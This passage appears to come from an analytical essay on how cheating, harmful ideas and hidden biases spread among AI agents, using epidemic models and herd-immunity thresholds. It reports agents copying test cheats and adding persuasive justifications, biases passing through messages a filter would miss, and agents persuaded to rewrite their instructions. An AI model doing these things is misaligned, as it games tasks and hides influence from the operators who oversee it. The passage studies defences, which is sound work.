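In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across all tasks as work passed from agent to agent. On hard tasks, however, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it increased, and the justifications attached to the code became more persuasive. OpenAI's agents likewise mostly discussed tasks that its models had never solved. Removing broken or impossible tasks can therefore slow the spread of cheating as well as prevent some cheating from starting.

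An operator has to measure these quantities for its own agents, because models differ unpredictably. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in up to 85% of cases, and GPT-5.5 copied it in fewer than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, a later Claude model resisted completely, but the OpenAI models did not. A model can also have a low rate because it lacks the skill to copy the cheat, though that is unlikely if it reported the fault every time.

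### Ideas and hidden biases

Some ideas do behave more like infections. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one setting, pairs of agents exchanged messages and then lost everything except their saved files. Some ideas survived ten of these handovers, although their content often drifted as agents reworded them. If each contact passes an idea on with probability p, the idea spreads when infected agents meet more than 1/p others on average.

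Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the spread of harmful ideas between agents a real but currently limited risk. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, some models resisted them almost entirely, and ideas that could spread only through posts failed to do so in a simulated social network. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune.

That warning worked much better than the rule in Vaid's experiments, where every agent's instructions already forbade the cheat. Perhaps instructions protect better against persuasion than against evidence that breaking a rule works. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

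The remedy for infection does apply here. Once an idea is stored in many agents' files, the operator has to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the rest will pass it back to those that were reset.

Other influences spread through messages in which a person would notice nothing wrong. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a hidden bias towards a particular animal. The bias reached other agents through messages that never mentioned the animal. It weakened with distance from the first agent, and by the sixth agent the effect was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals tested. A similar experiment on truthfulness produced differences of less than two percentage points.

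A filter that reads messages would probably miss such a bias, but the effect seems to depend on the agents sharing a model. Weckbecker and colleagues report that the hidden association is specific to each model. Mixing models within a team of agents might therefore interrupt the spread, but the study tested only chains that each used a single model.

### How many agents need protection

Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of others that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share c of the population is fully immune, each case infects only R0 × (1 − c) others. An outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1, which gives the herd immunity threshold:

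c > 1 − 1/R0

For R0 = 4, the threshold is 75%. Immunity at this level also protects people who are not immune, because outbreaks die out before reaching most of them.

Real protection is rarely complete. If it prevents a share e of infections, each case infects R0 × (1 − ec) others, and the threshold becomes

c > (1 − 1/R0) / e

If R0 = 4 and the protection is 80% effective, about 94% of agents need it (0.75 / 0.8). The table shows how quickly the required share exceeds 100%, which is impossible to meet.

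| R0 | Perfect protection | 80% protection | 60% protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 83% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | Not achievable |
| 10 | 90% | Not achievable | Not achievable |

An operator that controls every agent can change all their instructions at once, so it has no reason to stop at protecting 94% of them. The threshold is more useful when agents belong to many owners and some will remain unprotected.

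Cheating can still spread after protection passes the threshold. If R0 is 4 and every agent has 80% protection, each case infects 0.8 others on average, so one initial case leads to about five in total. Agents can also start cheating without being infected by another agent. If 2% of them do, about 10% could end up cheating.

The formula assumes that agents mix at random and have similar numbers of contacts. A shared record breaks that assumption. If 1,000 agents read one entry and each has a 1% chance of copying it, that entry produces ten new cases on average. Protecting the record would then prevent more cases than protecting another hundred agents.

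Operators can also lower R0 itself, much more easily than public health officials can. If an agent has 20 contacts and a 20% chance of influencing each, R0 is 4. Limiting the agent to four contacts reduces R0 to 0.8 before anyone adds a defence. However, this also limits how far useful ideas and warnings spread.

### The epidemic model in the Agent-Native Immune System

Shen and colleagues describe the spread of "agent viruses" and vaccines with four equations:

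dS/dt = −βSI + γR − δVS

dI/dt = βSI − σI

dR/dt = σI − γR

dV/dt = δVS + ηH − ωV

S, I, R and V are the numbers of susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated agents. Infection spreads at a rate set by β, infected agents recover at rate σ, and recovered agents become susceptible again at rate γ. The term ηH represents the production and distribution of new vaccines, and ω is the rate at which protection wears off.

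In a fixed population, an agent that leaves one group has to enter another, so the right-hand sides of the four equations should add up to zero. Here they add up to ηH − ωV, because new vaccines create agents instead of protecting existing ones, and agents whose protection wears off disappear instead of becoming susceptible.

The error can be large. In a population of 1,000 agents with no infection, if ηH is 20 agents a day and ω is 1% a day, the equations settle at 2,000 vaccinated agents, twice as many as exist.

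The term δVS is also a problem. Shen and colleagues define δ as the chance that a vaccinated agent blocks an infection, but in the equations it sets how fast susceptible agents become vaccinated through contact with vaccinated ones. Vaccinated agents never become infected in the model, so their protection is perfect whatever the value of δ.

A small repair fixes both problems. Let ν be the rate at which the operator vaccinates susceptible agents and e the share of infections that the vaccine prevents:

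dS/dt = −βSI + γR − νS + ωV

dI/dt = βSI + (1 − e)βVI − σI

dR/dt = σI − γR

dV/dt = νS − (1 − e)βVI − ωV

These add up to zero. At the start of an outbreak, infections grow if β(S + (1 − e)V) is greater than σ. This is the herd immunity condition again, with R0 equal to β times the number of agents divided by σ. The repaired model still assumes random mixing, and it needs measured values before it can predict anything.

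### Genetic diversity and copies of one model

Each person has only a few kinds of MHC molecule, and each kind can display only some protein fragments. Somayaji and colleagues explain that this leaves people vulnerable to germs whose fragments their MHC molecules display poorly. The human population has thousands of MHC variants, so a germ that evades one person's T cells may not evade the next person's. Natural selection probably maintains this variety partly because germs adapt to the common variants, which gives people with rare ones an advantage.

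Variety in people's immune systems protects a population from a germ that could defeat everyone, but it does much less for any one person. The same distinction applies to AI agents. Suppose a company runs ten agents, and each model has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a new attack.

| | Ten copies of one model | Ten models with independent weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerable agents | 1 | 1 |
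| Chance that all ten are vulnerable | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance that at least one is vulnerable | 10% | 65% |

A species survives if some of its members do, so the second row matters most for it. A company whose agents all know the same secret should care more about the third row, because a single leak exposes the secret. Using ten models would make things worse for that company.

Using a variety of models helps more against misbehaviour that spreads between agents. Suppose each misbehaving agent would pass the behaviour to four others if all were susceptible (an R0 of 4). If only one agent in five is susceptible and agents mix at random, that number falls to 0.8, and the spread dies out because it is below 1. But different models share weaknesses, just as monitors share errors. Hu and colleagues found that cheats spread from agents built on small open-weight models to stronger models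 from other companies.

A developer can repair all copies of one model at once, which is not possible in any animal population. With ten different models, someone has to find, write and test up to ten repairs, and the weakness remains in some agents until the last repair is ready. A faulty repair also reaches every copy, so it is safer to try it on a small share of the agents first. Developers cannot recall open-weight models that other people have already downloaded. Repairing a model also does not clean the agents' saved files, where a harmful idea may remain for the next model to read.

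### Defences that spread by themselves

Some researchers have proposed defences that multiply like the threats they fight. In one of the 1997 designs by Somayaji and colleagues, a program that found an intrusion could copy itself to other computers on the network to look for the same problem. The programs would also monitor one another, to reduce the risk that one would malfunction and keep multiplying.

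In *Principles of Security*, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013) extend the idea to the whole internet. They argue that attackers have a built-in advantage because malicious software can copy and distribute itself, while most security software protects one computer at a time and does not pass on what it detects. They propose security software that spreads by itself without doing damage, and routers that regulate harmful traffic before it reaches its target.

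The body produces and feeds immune cells, lets them into its tissues and normally does not attack them. A defensive agent arriving on a stranger's computer has none of these advantages. Other security software may reasonably treat it as an intruder. It also has to use resources for defence, so a program that only copies itself may outcompete it. If its copies can change, some may lose their useful function and keep spreading. The body faces a similar risk when blood and immune cells become cancerous, as in leukaemias and lymphomas.

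The computer worm Welchia showed some of these problems in 2003. It removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the update that closed the security hole both had used. It did this without the computer owners' permission, and its traffic disrupted networks.

Developers could put defensive agents in a position similar to that of immune cells by having a trusted organisation sign each one digitally, with a signature that expires after a fixed time. Shen and colleagues' design includes both features. Agents verify the source of a shared vaccine before loading it, and vaccines have an expiry date. But an operator that can install a signed defence on all its agents can usually send it as an ordinary update, without the defence copying itself. Self-copying is most useful where no one has authority over all the machines, but it is also hardest to justify there.

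Agents may also spread protection through conversation. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had received a warning sometimes persuaded infected agents to remove the harmful instructions from their files. This helped, but an agent that edits its instructions at another agent's request could also be persuaded to delete legitimate ones.

The proposal to regulate traffic carries less risk than a defence that copies itself, and it suits AI agents better. An operator can route messages between its agents through a gateway, limit how many agents one message reaches and cut off an agent that starts sending unusual requests. The operator can also undo the gateway's rules if they block useful work.
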